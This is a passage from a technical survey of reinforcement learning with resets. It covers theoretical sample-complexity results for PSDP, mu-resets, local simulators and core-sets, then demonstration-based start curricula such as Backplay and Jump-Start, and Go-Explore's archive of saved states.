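Suppose it does, and freezes that rule. At step 1, action 0 then earns 0 from S and 1 from U, for an average of 3/4. Action 1 averages only 1/4. It earns 1 from S but 0 from U, because from U it leads to Z, where the frozen rule takes the wrong action. PSDP therefore picks action 0. From the ordinary start, its policy goes to B and earns 0, while the optimal policy earns 1.

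More data would help for a given γ, but γ can be arbitrarily small while the concentrability stays at 4, so no number of episodes based on the concentrability alone is enough for every γ. The additive guarantee of Bagnell and colleagues does not rule out this failure either, because μ differs so much from the ordinary start at step 1 that the penalty exceeds 1.

If the class were complete, it would contain the rule "1 in S, 0 in U", which is the best response to the frozen mistake. PSDP would find this rule and earn the full reward from S. Completeness therefore lets the learner recover from errors at later steps. CPI fails on the same example if it starts with action 0 everywhere, because no policy in the class has a large enough average advantage under μ, so CPI stops immediately.

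### Unreachable states and compounding errors

The example depends on U, a state that only a reset can reach. PSDP accepted worse performance in S, where every real episode begins, to do better in U. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a μ that includes such a state somewhat unnatural, so they also study the case in which μ is a mixture of the states that policies in the class visit. That excludes U, and PSDP then finds a good policy with enough data, but the number of episodes the guarantee requires grows as C^O(H).

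The growth comes from compounding errors. A small mistake at the last step changes which action looks best one step earlier, and if no policy in the class responds well, the resulting mistake can be larger by a factor of about C. Up to a constant, the paper's bound on the final loss is H(1 + C)^H times the error in a single round. With C = 2 and H = 20, that factor is about 70 billion, and random guessing would take less work on a lock of that length.

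In one constructed environment, errors do grow exponentially even though μ is a mixture of policies in the class, so this rate is not just a weakness in the proof. But the environment has only about H² states, and an algorithm that keeps a table of states can solve it with polynomially many episodes from the same μ. The failure in this case therefore comes from PSDP's step-by-step method rather than from the information available.

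They obtain a similar exponential rate under another condition, pushforward concentrability. This is the largest ratio P(s′|s, a)/μ_{h+1}(s′), where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The condition requires μ to cover every possible successor of every state, even the successors of states that no policy reaches. In the two-step example, the largest ratio is at least 1/γ, or 1,000, because one action always leads from U to Z and μ almost never produces Z.

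### The case left open, and its answer

Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether some other algorithm could succeed with a realizable class and resets from μ. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) settled this question with results obtained from the language model GPT 5.6 Pro. The answer depends on the kind of coverage μ provides.

Even if μ covers every state that any policy can visit from the ordinary start, with a ratio of at most 4, the learner may still need 2^Ω(H) episodes. Li again uses a lock with unrecognizable positions, but designs it so that the learner can't work backwards from the end. Resets to the second half of the episode lead to a reward of 1/2 or 0 equally often, whatever the learner does. Resets to the first half can lead to a reward of 1, but only if every remaining action up to the last one that matters is correct, including those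 in the second half. So the learner needs the second half of the sequence to test the first, but can't learn the second half separately.

If pushforward concentrability is bounded, this construction is impossible, and the exponent falls from H to √H. Li's algorithm, BlockPSDP, divides the episode into √H blocks and works backwards through them. Within each block it plays random actions and then chooses all the block's rules at once, so errors can multiply only where two blocks meet. This takes on the order of A^√H episodes. For an episode of 100 steps with two actions and a pushforward concentrability of 2, PSDP's errors can double at 99 boundaries, growing by a factor of about 6 × 10^29. With ten blocks of ten steps, they can double at only nine, a factor of 512, but playing random actions within a block multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 1,000.

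Li also proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than exponential in √H under these assumptions. That rate is better than in the case without realizability, but it still isn't efficient for long episodes.

### Adding a local simulator to μ

In the lock with distractors, the learner fails because it sees each image only once. If it could return to an image from the last step and try both actions repeatedly, it could tell the three kinds of state apart. Either action yields a reward half the time in a dead end, while one action yields a reward in a correct position and the other does in a distractor.

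Krishnamurthy and colleagues build on this idea in PLHR, an algorithm with access to both μ and a local simulator. It draws a moderate number of observations from μ at each step and uses them as the states of a small model. To model where an action leads from one of these observations, it takes the action in the simulator and matches the resulting observation to the stored ones it resembles. Two observations count as similar if a set of test policies earns about the same reward from both, which PLHR checks by resetting to each one many times. It works backwards from the last step, and if a later check contradicts an earlier match, it goes back and corrects the model. It then returns the policy in the class that scores highest in the model.

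For Block MDPs with bounded pushforward concentrability, PLHR needs only polynomially many episodes, and it doesn't assume that the class is realizable or complete. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't know whether bounding ordinary concentrability would be enough, or whether the result extends beyond Block MDPs. All their exponential lower bounds for learning without both kinds of reset use Block MDPs, so combining the two overcomes those particular obstacles.

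### What a local simulator does for learning values

The results so far concern learners that choose among policies. If a learner instead chooses among value functions, a local simulator helps even without μ, because it removes the double-sampling problem.

Such a learner tests whether each candidate function is consistent from one step to the next, meaning that the value of an action equals the average of its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct candidate gives this action a value of 1/2, but each time the learner tries the action it reaches a state worth either 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 1/4. A wrong candidate that assigns 1/2 to the action and to both next states has no error at this step, but has a squared error of 1/4 at the next step, when the reward is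 0 or 1. The two candidates therefore have the same total error.

The correct candidate looks bad because its squared error on a single sample combines its inconsistency with the randomness of the next state. If the learner can reset to the same state and repeat the action 100 times, it can compare the candidate with the average outcome. The correct candidate's expected squared error then drops from 1/4 to 1/400, while the wrong candidate's error at the next step stays at 1/4. Without resets, the learner may never see the same state again. The usual alternative requires Bellman completeness, which means that the class contains the one-step update of every function in it. This is the counterpart of policy completeness for value functions.

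Mhammedi and colleagues use this resampling in an algorithm called SimGolf. It repeats four steps:

1. Among the candidates that are still consistent with the data, choose the one that promises the highest reward from the start.
2. Play one episode with the policy that follows this candidate.
3. Return to each state in the episode and sample the chosen action many times.
4. Discard every candidate whose squared error against these averages is too large.

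If the class contains the optimal action values, SimGolf finds a policy within ε of the optimum using on the order of H^5 C² log|Q|/ε^4 episodes, ignoring smaller factors, where C is the coverability and |Q| is the number of candidates. The learner doesn't need to know which distribution achieves this coverability. The bound is polynomial but large. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, it exceeds 2^H for every horizon H up to 42, even without the constants and logarithms. SimGolf is also computationally inefficient, because nobody knows a fast way to do its first step for a rich class.

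This is consistent with the result that low coverability doesn't help a policy learner even with a generative model, because the two learners start with different knowledge. A class of 2^H policies is enough for the image lock, since a policy only has to list the right actions. A value function has to assign higher values to correct positions than to dead ends, which requires distinguishing the two. The class of value functions for those locks is so large that even its logarithm is exponential in H, which makes SimGolf's bound exponential too.

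A small class of value functions may contain a lot of information about the states. Values can also be simpler to represent than policies. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of experts whose values all fit in one two-dimensional class, while any policy class containing all of them must be exponentially large.

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that coverability and a function class containing the optimal values are not enough without resets. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that similar assumptions are not enough when the learner has only a fixed dataset. The learner can fail even with just four candidate functions, Bellman completeness, and data that cover the optimal policy well.

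### Core-sets: returning where the estimates are unreliable

A learner with a local simulator still has to choose which states to reset to. In a linear model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of d known features, so a learner that knows the values of d actions with linearly independent features can calculate all the others. In practice the measured values are noisy, so the learner needs a set of state-action pairs, called a core-set, that covers the directions in feature space well. It resets to the pairs in this set to measure their values, and it adds a new pair when it can't reliably predict that pair's value from the existing ones.

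Yin and colleagues (2022) used core-sets to learn efficiently when the values of every policy are linear in the features. Gen Li and colleagues (2021) assumed only that the optimal values are linear and that the best action in each state beats the others by a fixed margin. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) notes in its overview that learners without resets can need exponentially many episodes under the same margin condition, so this second result shows a clear benefit of resets.

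RVFS, the other algorithm that Mhammedi and colleagues propose, extends core-sets to nonlinear functions such as neural networks. It keeps a value estimate and a core-set for each step of the episode. From each pair in a core-set, it runs the policy given by its current estimates and tests the estimates at every state it reaches. If a test fails, the policy has reached states that the earlier data didn't represent. RVFS then adds the pair that led to the failure to the core-set and refits the estimates from there. When all the tests pass, it trains an ordinary policy to imitate the result, so that the final policy doesn't need a simulator.

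Unlike a good μ for PSDP, a core-set contains states where the learner's estimates have proved wrong, and it changes as the learner improves.

RVFS avoids SimGolf's computational problem but requires stronger assumptions. Some distribution must have low pushforward concentrability, and the value function class must contain either the value functions of all policies or just the optimal one, in which case the best action must also be better than the others by a fixed margin. The imitation step also needs a suitable policy class. The bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of H^23, which is about 10^30 for H = 20, so the guarantee is useful mainly for showing that the problem is not exponentially hard.

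The main bounds, arranged by type of access, are:

| Access during training | What the class must contain | Coverage | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | one-step improvements of all its policies | coverability 2 | can need 2^Ω(H) |
| μ | one-step improvements of all its policies | bounded concentrability | polynomial |
| μ | an optimal policy | ratio of at most 4 for every possible policy | can need 2^Ω(H) |
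| μ | an optimal policy | bounded pushforward concentrability | exponential in √H |
| μ | no requirement | concentrability 6 | can need 2^Ω(H) |
| μ and local simulator | no requirement (Block MDPs only) | bounded pushforward concentrability | polynomial |
| Local simulator | the optimal action values | bounded coverability | polynomial |

### Learning a reset distribution

If no μ is given, the learner can try to build one from a policy cover. In a Block MDP, this is a set of policies that includes, for each hidden state, at least one that reaches it about as often as any policy can. To get a starting state, the learner picks a policy from the cover at random and runs it from the ordinary start up to step h, which needs no simulator.

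*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) introduces HOMER, an algorithm that learns a policy cover for Block MDPs one step at a time. Suppose HOMER already has covers for the steps before h.

1. It uses the cover for step h − 1 to collect transitions, each consisting of an observation, a random action and the next observation.
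2. It makes fake transitions by replacing the next observation with one from another transition, and trains a classifier to tell the real ones from the fake ones. The classifier must first sort observations into a limited number of groups.
3. For each group, it runs PSDP with a reward of 1 for reaching that group at step h. The resulting policies form the cover for step h.

After the last step, it runs PSDP once more with the task's actual reward. The classifier groups two observations together only if the probability of reaching one is a fixed multiple of the probability of reaching the other, whatever the preceding observation and action. A policy that reaches one of them as often as possible therefore also reaches the other as often as possible.

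HOMER guarantees that for each hidden state, some policy in the cover reaches it at least half as often as the policy best at reaching it. If the cover for a step has N policies, choosing among them uniformly at random reaches each state at least 1/(2N) as often as that best policy would. The resulting μ has a concentrability of at most 2N, or 20 for ten policies. It also contains no unreachable states like U. In a test problem where random play finds the best reward with probability 10^−100, HOMER consistently found a near-optimal policy.

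This is consistent with the result that a policy learner can't find μ on its own, because HOMER is also given a class of functions for grouping observations. Its bound grows with the logarithm of the size of that class, which would have to be enormous for the image lock with arbitrary images. HOMER still requires policy completeness for both the real and the artificial rewards, because it relies on PSDP. The number of episodes it needs rises steeply if some hidden state is hard to reach even for the best policy.

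Background changes can break HOMER's grouping. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent walking through a park past a pond with ducks. The ducks' movements are irrelevant to the task, but they help the classifier tell real transitions from fake ones, so HOMER may create a separate group for every combination of the agent's and the ducks' positions. With ten places to stand and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, that could mean 10,000 groups instead of ten.

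The PPE algorithm predicts which sequence of actions led to an observation, and the ducks don't help with that prediction. If it can't distinguish two sequences by where they end up, it discards one. The number of episodes it needs depends on the ten places rather than the 10,000 combinations, but the guarantee holds only if the agent's actions have nearly deterministic effects.

### What coverage means for a language model

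For language models, resets are easy, and the transitions are deterministic, so they don't cause the double-sampling problem. Coverage, however, is much harder. Every sequence of tokens leads to its own state, so no μ covers all policies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10^14 possible texts of three tokens. Low pushforward concentrability would require μ to give each of these texts a substantial probability, which is impossible. The positive results for BlockPSDP, PLHR and RVFS therefore don't apply directly, and SimGolf's bound becomes useless. But μ can still cover one good policy, for example if it consists of prefixes of that policy's solutions. It can also cover a class of policies that all stay close to the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), because the base model's answers can then serve as μ.

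Recent theoretical work on language models mostly studies how well the base model covers good answers, rather than how well μ covers good states. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that pretraining makes later training effective by giving good answers enough probability. It distinguishes coverage of whole answers, including the reasoning, from coverage of final answers alone. Covering final answers is a weaker requirement, and it is enough when only the final answer matters and one can sample many attempts and keep the best.

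An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) supports this view, though it used only one problem from the AIME mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stalled at around 10% correct during reinforcement learning, while a copy that had first learned the correct derivation by supervised training quickly reached about 85%. The unmodified model rarely produced the full chain of reasoning, so it rarely received a reward.

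A policy that starts with good coverage may lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average number of answers a model must write before it produces an optimal one. The paper constructs a problem in which this number is at most 6 for the base model, but becomes exponentially large in 1/√ε, where ε is the target accuracy, during training with a basic policy gradient method. The average reward rises throughout, because the model shifts probability to answers that are better than average but not optimal. The model then needs exponentially many steps to recover, even with exact gradients.

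This construction needs some rewards strictly between 0 and 1. If there is a single question and every answer is either right or wrong, the average reward is the probability of an optimal answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Huang and colleagues prevent the collapse with what they call reference resets. Training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, and they periodically replace that model with the latest policy. This changes the penalty but leaves the state from which an answer begins unchanged.

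Resetting to prefixes protects coverage in a more limited way. If the prefixes come from a fixed set of correct solutions, the learner keeps practicing from those states however its policy changes. But it still has to write the continuations itself, and if it stops producing good ones, the prefixes alone won't restore them.

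## Starting episodes from states in a demonstration

PSDP needs a distribution of useful starting states, and a recording of someone doing the task can provide one. If the demonstrator succeeded, the recorded states lead from the ordinary start to the reward, and at least one good policy visits them. The learner can ignore the demonstrator's actions and find its own, so it may outperform the demonstrator.

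Researchers have used three main designs. They draw starting states at random along the demonstration, or they begin near its end and move the start backwards as the learner improves. If they can't reset the environment, they have another policy act first and hand over to the learner partway through the episode. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022, but the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces the idea of beginning near the goal to an earlier method by Asada and colleagues called "learning from easy missions".

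### Random starts along the demonstration

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. They started some training episodes from a random state in a randomly chosen demonstration. The learner continued from there for the usual number of steps, with the demonstration's final arrangement of blocks as its goal. All tests began from the ordinary start.

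Their method also trained the policy to copy the demonstrator's action wherever the learner estimated that action to have a higher value than the policy's own. The table compares the method with and without resets.

| Task | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, reward only for the full tower | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks, reward only for the full tower | 99% | 89% |
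| 4 blocks, reward only for the full tower | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks, reward for each block | 91% | 73% |
| 5 blocks, reward for each block | 49% | 50% |
| 6 blocks, reward for each block | 4% | 32% |

Resets helped a great deal on the hardest tasks but lowered success on several easier ones. According to Nair and colleagues, resets help because adding to a tall tower risks knocking over blocks that already earn a reward, so the learner learns to stop early unless it regularly starts from taller towers and receives the higher rewards. But random starts also make late states more common in training than in real episodes, which inflates the value estimates. This can hurt when the learner could have finished the task without resets.

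The evidence for the tallest towers is thin because each method had only two runs with five blocks and one with six. Without the copying term, training never succeeded on the longer tasks, so the resets were probably not enough by themselves.

*DeepMimic* (2018) uses the same sampling rule, under the name reference state initialization, to teach simulated characters to imitate motion clips. A clip contains poses but no actions, so the policy must learn how to move the joints. The reward measures how closely the character matches the clip at each moment.

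A backflip is hard to learn from a fixed start because jumping and then failing to land earns less reward than not jumping. If some episodes start in mid-air, the policy can learn to land before it has learned to jump well. It also experiences the high reward for being upside down in the air.

When *DeepMimic* removed the random starts, the backflip's average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.791 to 0.730, but the character now made a small backwards hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. The return hardly changed for walking or a spinning kick. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although the behaviour was reportedly consistent across several.

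### Moving the start backwards

Random starts waste many episodes on states from which the learner can't yet succeed. In the 20-step combination lock, only one start in 20 falls on the step that the learner is ready to learn, so random starts may need up to about 4,000 episodes, compared with 200 for PSDP's backward order. Even 4,000 is far fewer than random play needs from the ordinary start.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied the backward order to an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull just to reach the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Their demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes, with the help of a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The training procedure has four steps:

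1. Restore the game to a state near the end of the demonstration, chosen at random from a small window.
2. Let the current policy play on, and train it with an ordinary policy gradient method.
3. When at least 20% of episodes match or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game, move the window slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the window reaches the beginning of the game.

The policy keeps a memory of recent frames, so it first receives the few demonstration steps just before its starting state. In an early use of masking, Salimans and Chen leave those steps out of the training loss. Later work masks the prefixes of written answers in the same way.

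The trained policy scored 74,500. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrators had and used a key that they hadn't known would reappear after a while. The best earlier result listed in the paper is 41,098, by a method that learned from YouTube videos. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames, which was too much to repeat to test how reliable the result was.

They also tested the method on a toy problem much like the lock. For a problem of length N, the number of steps needed grew with N² instead of exponentially, because there are N positions to learn and each attempt takes up to N steps.

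In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar method, but moved the starting point on a fixed schedule. In a set of 100 mazes, episodes first started at most three steps from the end of the demonstration. The range of starting points then moved back in stages until every episode began at the ordinary start. They compared this schedule with starting at random points along the same demonstrations.

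With demonstrations of the shortest path, Backplay came within five steps of the shortest route in all 100 mazes. Training from random starts did so in 91 mazes, and training from the ordinary start did so in none. With slightly longer demonstrations, training from random starts did about as well as Backplay but generally took longer.

The order mattered more in Pommerman, a four-player game in which players try to blow each other up. When the only reward came at the end of the game, agents trained with Backplay learned to beat strong opponents, while agents trained with random starts or ordinary training learned almost nothing from the ordinary start. This fits the theoretical analysis by Resnick and colleagues, in which the disadvantage of random starts grows with the distance to the goal.

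It is less clear when to move the starting state. Salimans and Chen found a success threshold crucial on Montezuma's Revenge and could not get good results with a fixed schedule. Resnick and colleagues also tried a threshold but found it unnecessarily slow. In their experience, moving the starting state too late only makes training take longer, whereas moving it too early does harm.

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) gave each starting state a fixed amount of training to keep the total predictable. It searched for likely ways a simulated car could hit a pedestrian, and the backward method still improved every example it was given. A threshold is probably most useful on very long tasks, where it is hard to guess in advance how much practice each part needs.

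Later work also favours moving the start backwards over choosing it at random. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) uses a separate backward-moving start for each demonstration, and its method learns to stack three blocks from 20 demonstrations in under 10 million samples. Learning took far more samples when the random starts of Nair and colleagues were used instead and the rest of the method stayed the same. Comparing the two papers' results directly would be unfair because their underlying learning algorithms differ.

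### Growing starting states from the goal

If there is no demonstration, a single example of the finished task may be enough. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) start from a finished state, such as a key already in its lock, and let the robot take random actions for 50 steps. The states it passes through become new starting states. After each round of training, Florensa and colleagues keep the starting states from which the learner succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and have the robot take more random actions from there.

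Changing the joint angles directly could put part of the arm inside another object, whereas random actions lead only to possible states.

The ordinary starts in these tasks already included any feasible arm position with the object within 40 centimetres of its target. Yet policies trained from these starts alone succeeded only about 10% of the time at placing a ring on a peg and 2% at inserting a key. These successes came from starts where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. Policies trained with the reverse curriculum also learned to succeed from many distant starts.

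A widely spread reset distribution may not be enough for a policy gradient method, even if it covers the right states. The learner also needs enough starts from which it sometimes succeeds. When Florensa and colleagues dropped the 10–90% rule and expanded from every starting state, learning was slower but still better than with ordinary starts.

The method needs a task that random actions can partly undo. For example, a robot can pull a key back out of a lock but can't restore a broken glass. Random actions can also lead to states irrelevant to the task. In the comparison by Resnick and colleagues, the method came within five steps of the shortest route in 51 of the 100 mazes, while Backplay did so in all 100.

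Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, add that the starting states generated in one round can be unrepresentative, so the policy may overfit to them or the starts may spread outwards more slowly. To reduce this problem, they train several policies in parallel, each with its own value estimator, and periodically exchange the estimators.

### Letting another policy play the opening

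All the methods so far need a simulator that can restore a saved state or set one directly. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) avoids this requirement with a guide policy, which plays the first h steps of each episode before the learner takes over. At first the guide plays almost the whole episode. Each time the two together perform well enough, h decreases, until the learner plays from the beginning.

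The guide can come from demonstrations, earlier training or hand-written rules. The method could in principle run on a physical robot, although the reported experiments are in simulation. Its disadvantage compared with a reset is that the guide has to play the opening again in every episode.

Uchendu and colleagues show that simply giving the learner a copy of the guide and continuing training works badly for methods that rely on value estimates. The new value estimates are poor, and training on them soon ruins the good policy that was copied. Nair and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried to improve a policy first trained by imitation.

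The table compares Jump-Start with the same learning algorithm run without a guide. Both had access to the same data. The grasping figures are success rates, and the others are benchmark scores out of 100.

| Task | Data available | Without a guide | Jump-Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp any object | 20 demonstrations | 0% | 91% |
| Grasp any object | 20,000 demonstrations | 93% | 95% |
| Grasp a chosen object | 20 demonstrations | 29% | 54% |
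| Medium maze, varied starts and goals | 100,000 steps | 15.7 | 81.5 |
| Medium maze, varied starts and goals | 1 million steps | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Open a door with a robot hand | 100,000 steps | 50.2 | 28.5 |

As the door task shows, a guide helps most when data are scarce and can hurt performance when they are not. The guide must also be reasonably good. In the largest mazes, both methods scored close to zero when the guide was trained on 10,000 steps or fewer.

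Uchendu and colleagues also tried choosing h at random in every episode. On the task of grasping a chosen object with 20 demonstrations, this succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 54% when h was reduced gradually. They conclude that most of the benefit may come from reaching good states, whatever the order. But the order seems to matter in the mazes. In the medium maze with 100,000 steps of data, random switching scored 67.0 and the gradual schedule scored 81.5.

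Their theoretical guarantee requires the same coverage of an optimal policy's states as the bounds for CPI and PSDP, but the guide doesn't have to choose good actions in those states. If the learner updates only the first step after the handover, the method is the same as PSDP.

### Restarting from the learner's own memory

Tavakoli and colleagues replace the demonstrator with earlier versions of the learner. They save states that the learner has visited and restart some episodes from them, so that 10% of all interactions come from restarts. They choose the restart states in one of three ways:

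- uniformly from recently visited states;
- with a preference for states where the value estimate was most wrong;
- from the episodes that have earned the most reward so far.

They tested the first two rules on tasks with frequent rewards. Both clearly helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk, and uniform sampling did better than favouring large errors. The gains were small on an easier running task.

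Tavakoli and colleagues tested restarts from the best episodes on a robot that earns a reward only when it throws a ball into a target area. All 42 runs with restarts learned to hit the target just under half the time, while 80% of the runs without restarts learned nothing useful. They counted only runs in which the ball hit the target by luck during the first 50,000 steps, about 10% of all runs. The experiment shows that restarts can help a learner exploit a rare success, but not that they help it find one. Go-Explore uses saved states to search for such successes.

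### Poor demonstrations and random environments

A mediocre demonstration can still provide useful starting states, because the learner is trained to earn rewards rather than copy the demonstrator. When Resnick and colleagues used maze demonstrations that were ten steps longer than necessary, Backplay still found a shortest route in 54% of the mazes and a route at most five steps longer in 99%. The shortest routes were shorter in this experiment, which made the task easier. In Pommerman, Backplay also learned from states reached by a player who came second and so lost the game.

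A demonstration that leads in the wrong direction can slow learning. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a maze where the demonstrator wanders into a large side area and misses a shortcut near the beginning. A learner that practises mainly in the side area may take longer to find the shortcut than one that always starts at the entrance. A bad guide can cause a similar delay. If it stands still, the learner can't use those steps to explore until the guide's share of the episode has shrunk.

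Randomness is a problem because a single demonstration covers only a narrow path. Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic, and Salimans and Chen's policy depended heavily on this. When they made the game repeat the previous action with 25% probability on every frame, the policy's average score fell from 74,500 to about 10,000. As far as they knew, this was still higher than any earlier policy had scored under similar disturbances.

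More varied demonstrations can make the policy more robust. Resnick and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations from 100 maps of Pommerman, a game with random items and unpredictable opponents. It won 41.6% of 1,000 games on ten maps it had never seen. A player evenly matched with its opponents would win about 20%. But their maze policies did not generalize to new mazes at all, even after training on 100 mazes, which they suspect was too few.

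### When the learner can't use the starting states

The backward method assumes that the last part of the task is easy to learn, as it is for a lock, where only one action is left. This may not be true for a robot that can't walk yet. Saia tested such a case in a master's thesis, *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot learned to reach the goal in one in five runs when it always began from the ordinary start. Adding two hand-picked starting points further along the maze made the results worse.

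The robot spent most of its time near the new starting points and did not learn to walk between them. The resets also put it in its default pose with no velocity, which is unlikely to occur in the middle of a walk. Saia suggests this may have distorted the value estimates. In a simpler task, with a point moving around a wall, one extra starting point made learning possible where ordinary training had failed. Three extra starting points made learning faster but unstable. Starting states taken from a real trajectory avoid unnatural poses and velocities, and if they are close together, the learner can more easily connect what it learns from each.

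### Forgetting the end of the task

PSDP can't forget the later steps because it freezes their rules. When a single neural network learns the whole task, an update for an earlier starting state can also change what the policy does near the goal. Every successful episode from an earlier start still passes through the later part of the task, which gives some protection against forgetting it. But if the learner rarely reaches that part, it gets little practice on it.

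Resnick and colleagues saw success drop sharply each time the start moved back, and then usually recover. It occasionally fell to zero when training reached the ordinary start, though some policies recovered even then. In Pommerman, they let each range of starting states overlap slightly with the previous one. Florensa and colleagues took about a third of the starts in each round from earlier rounds to prevent forgetting. Starting at random points along the whole demonstration avoids most of the problem, because the learner keeps practising every part.

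Even without forgetting, small mistakes add up as episodes get longer. If a game has 100 critical moments and the policy handles each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the game in 37% of episodes. At 95%, it does so in only 0.6%. This makes it hard to choose how much the policy should explore, because it needs some randomness to discover better actions, but too much keeps it from finishing a long game. Salimans and Chen had to tune this balance carefully for Montezuma's Revenge, and found no settings that worked for the full curriculum on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

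## Go-Explore: returning to states found by exploration

Go-Explore saves the states it comes across, returns to one of them and explores from there. It searches for its own demonstrations this way, whereas the backward method needs someone to play the game first. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced the algorithm on Uber's website. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later tested it on many more games and a simulated robot, and appeared in *Nature* in 2021.

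### Two ways to lose a promising place

Go-Explore is meant for tasks where rewards are rare or misleading, such as the Atari game Pitfall. The game's 255 rooms hold only 32 treasures, and many actions lose points, so most algorithms learn to stand still. The usual remedy is a reward bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but as of 2018 Lehman and colleagues knew of no algorithm that had scored above zero on Pitfall in the standard test without human demonstrations. They attributed this to a problem they call detachment.

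Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. By now it has forgotten how to reach the point where it stopped in the west maze. It has also used up the novelty bonus on the path to that point, so it has no incentive to go back.

Ecoffet and colleagues add a second problem, derailment, in which the agent's own exploration keeps it from getting back to a distant state. A single random action along the way can prevent the agent from reaching that state, but an agent that rarely acts randomly explores little once it arrives. Salimans and Chen had to tune this balance for long games. Go-Explore avoids the trade-off by returning without exploration and then exploring freely.

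### How the archive works

Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. For every cell it has reached, its archive holds one saved state, the actions that led there and the score so far. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for cells it has rarely visited.
2. Return to the saved state.
3. Take random actions for a while, up to 100 in Atari games.
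4. Assign every state along the way to a cell. If the cell is new, add it to the archive. If the archive already has it, keep whichever route is better, meaning the one with the higher score or the shorter one.

The simplest way to define a cell is to shrink the frame. In the 2018 version, Lehman and colleagues reduced each frame to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and two frames belonged to the same cell if they shrank to the same image. Nearly every frame becomes its own cell if the image keeps too much detail, while new places fall into cells already in the archive if it keeps too little.

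Ecoffet and colleagues therefore let the program adjust the resolution as it explores. It tries different settings on a sample of recent frames and gives each one the score

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. With a target of 1,000 cells, a setting that gives 1,000 equally full cells scores 1, and one that gives 4,000 equally full cells scores 0.5.

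Go-Explore chooses a cell with probability proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier explorations that passed through it. A cell visited by 99 explorations gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.71 for a cell visited by one.

There are three ways to return to the chosen state. The fastest is to restore a saved copy of the simulator. If the game is deterministic, the program can also replay the recorded actions from the start. If it is random, a trained policy has to navigate back to the state. In Montezuma's Revenge, Lehman and colleagues solved the first level 45 times faster by restoring than by replaying.

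Go-Explore's exploration method is crude. In most experiments it uses no neural network and just repeats the previous action with 95% probability, so that the agent moves in one direction for a while instead of jittering on the spot.

### An archive of six rooms

Consider a game with two rows of three rooms. The top row is A, B, C and the bottom row is D, E, F, with doors between all neighbouring rooms. The player starts in A, and a coin in D is worth 100 points. Each room is one cell, each exploration lasts two moves, and a higher score counts for more than a shorter route. The search might begin like this:

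| Round | Room chosen, and its chance | Random moves | Change to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 100% | right, down | adds B and E with 0 points |
| 2 | A, 33% | down, right | adds D with 100 points and replaces E's entry with one worth 100 |
| 3 | E, 22% | right, up | adds F and C with 100 points |
| 4 | B, 18% | right, then up into a wall | none, because this route to C has 0 points |

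After four rounds the archive covers the whole map. The replacement in round 2 also helps in round 3, because F and C start from a state in which the player already has the coin.

But the replacement could also do harm. Suppose B contained a key that opened a treasure chest in F, and only the first route to E passed through B and picked up the key. Because the cells record only the room, in round 2 Go-Explore would throw away the saved state in E that has the key. Cells have to distinguish states that differ in ways that matter later, and someone who doesn't know the game may not know which differences those are.

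The same method quickly solves the 20-step combination lock. Suppose each position is a cell, and the learner picks uniformly among the cells it has found, then tries one random action from there. It opens the lock after 420 tries on average, compared with about a million for random play from the start. PSDP needed fewer tries, but it had to be given the correct positions. Go-Explore finds them itself, as long as it can recognize when it has reached a new one. In the image lock, where nearly every observation is new, the archive would fill up with images of dead ends.

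### From a trajectory to a policy

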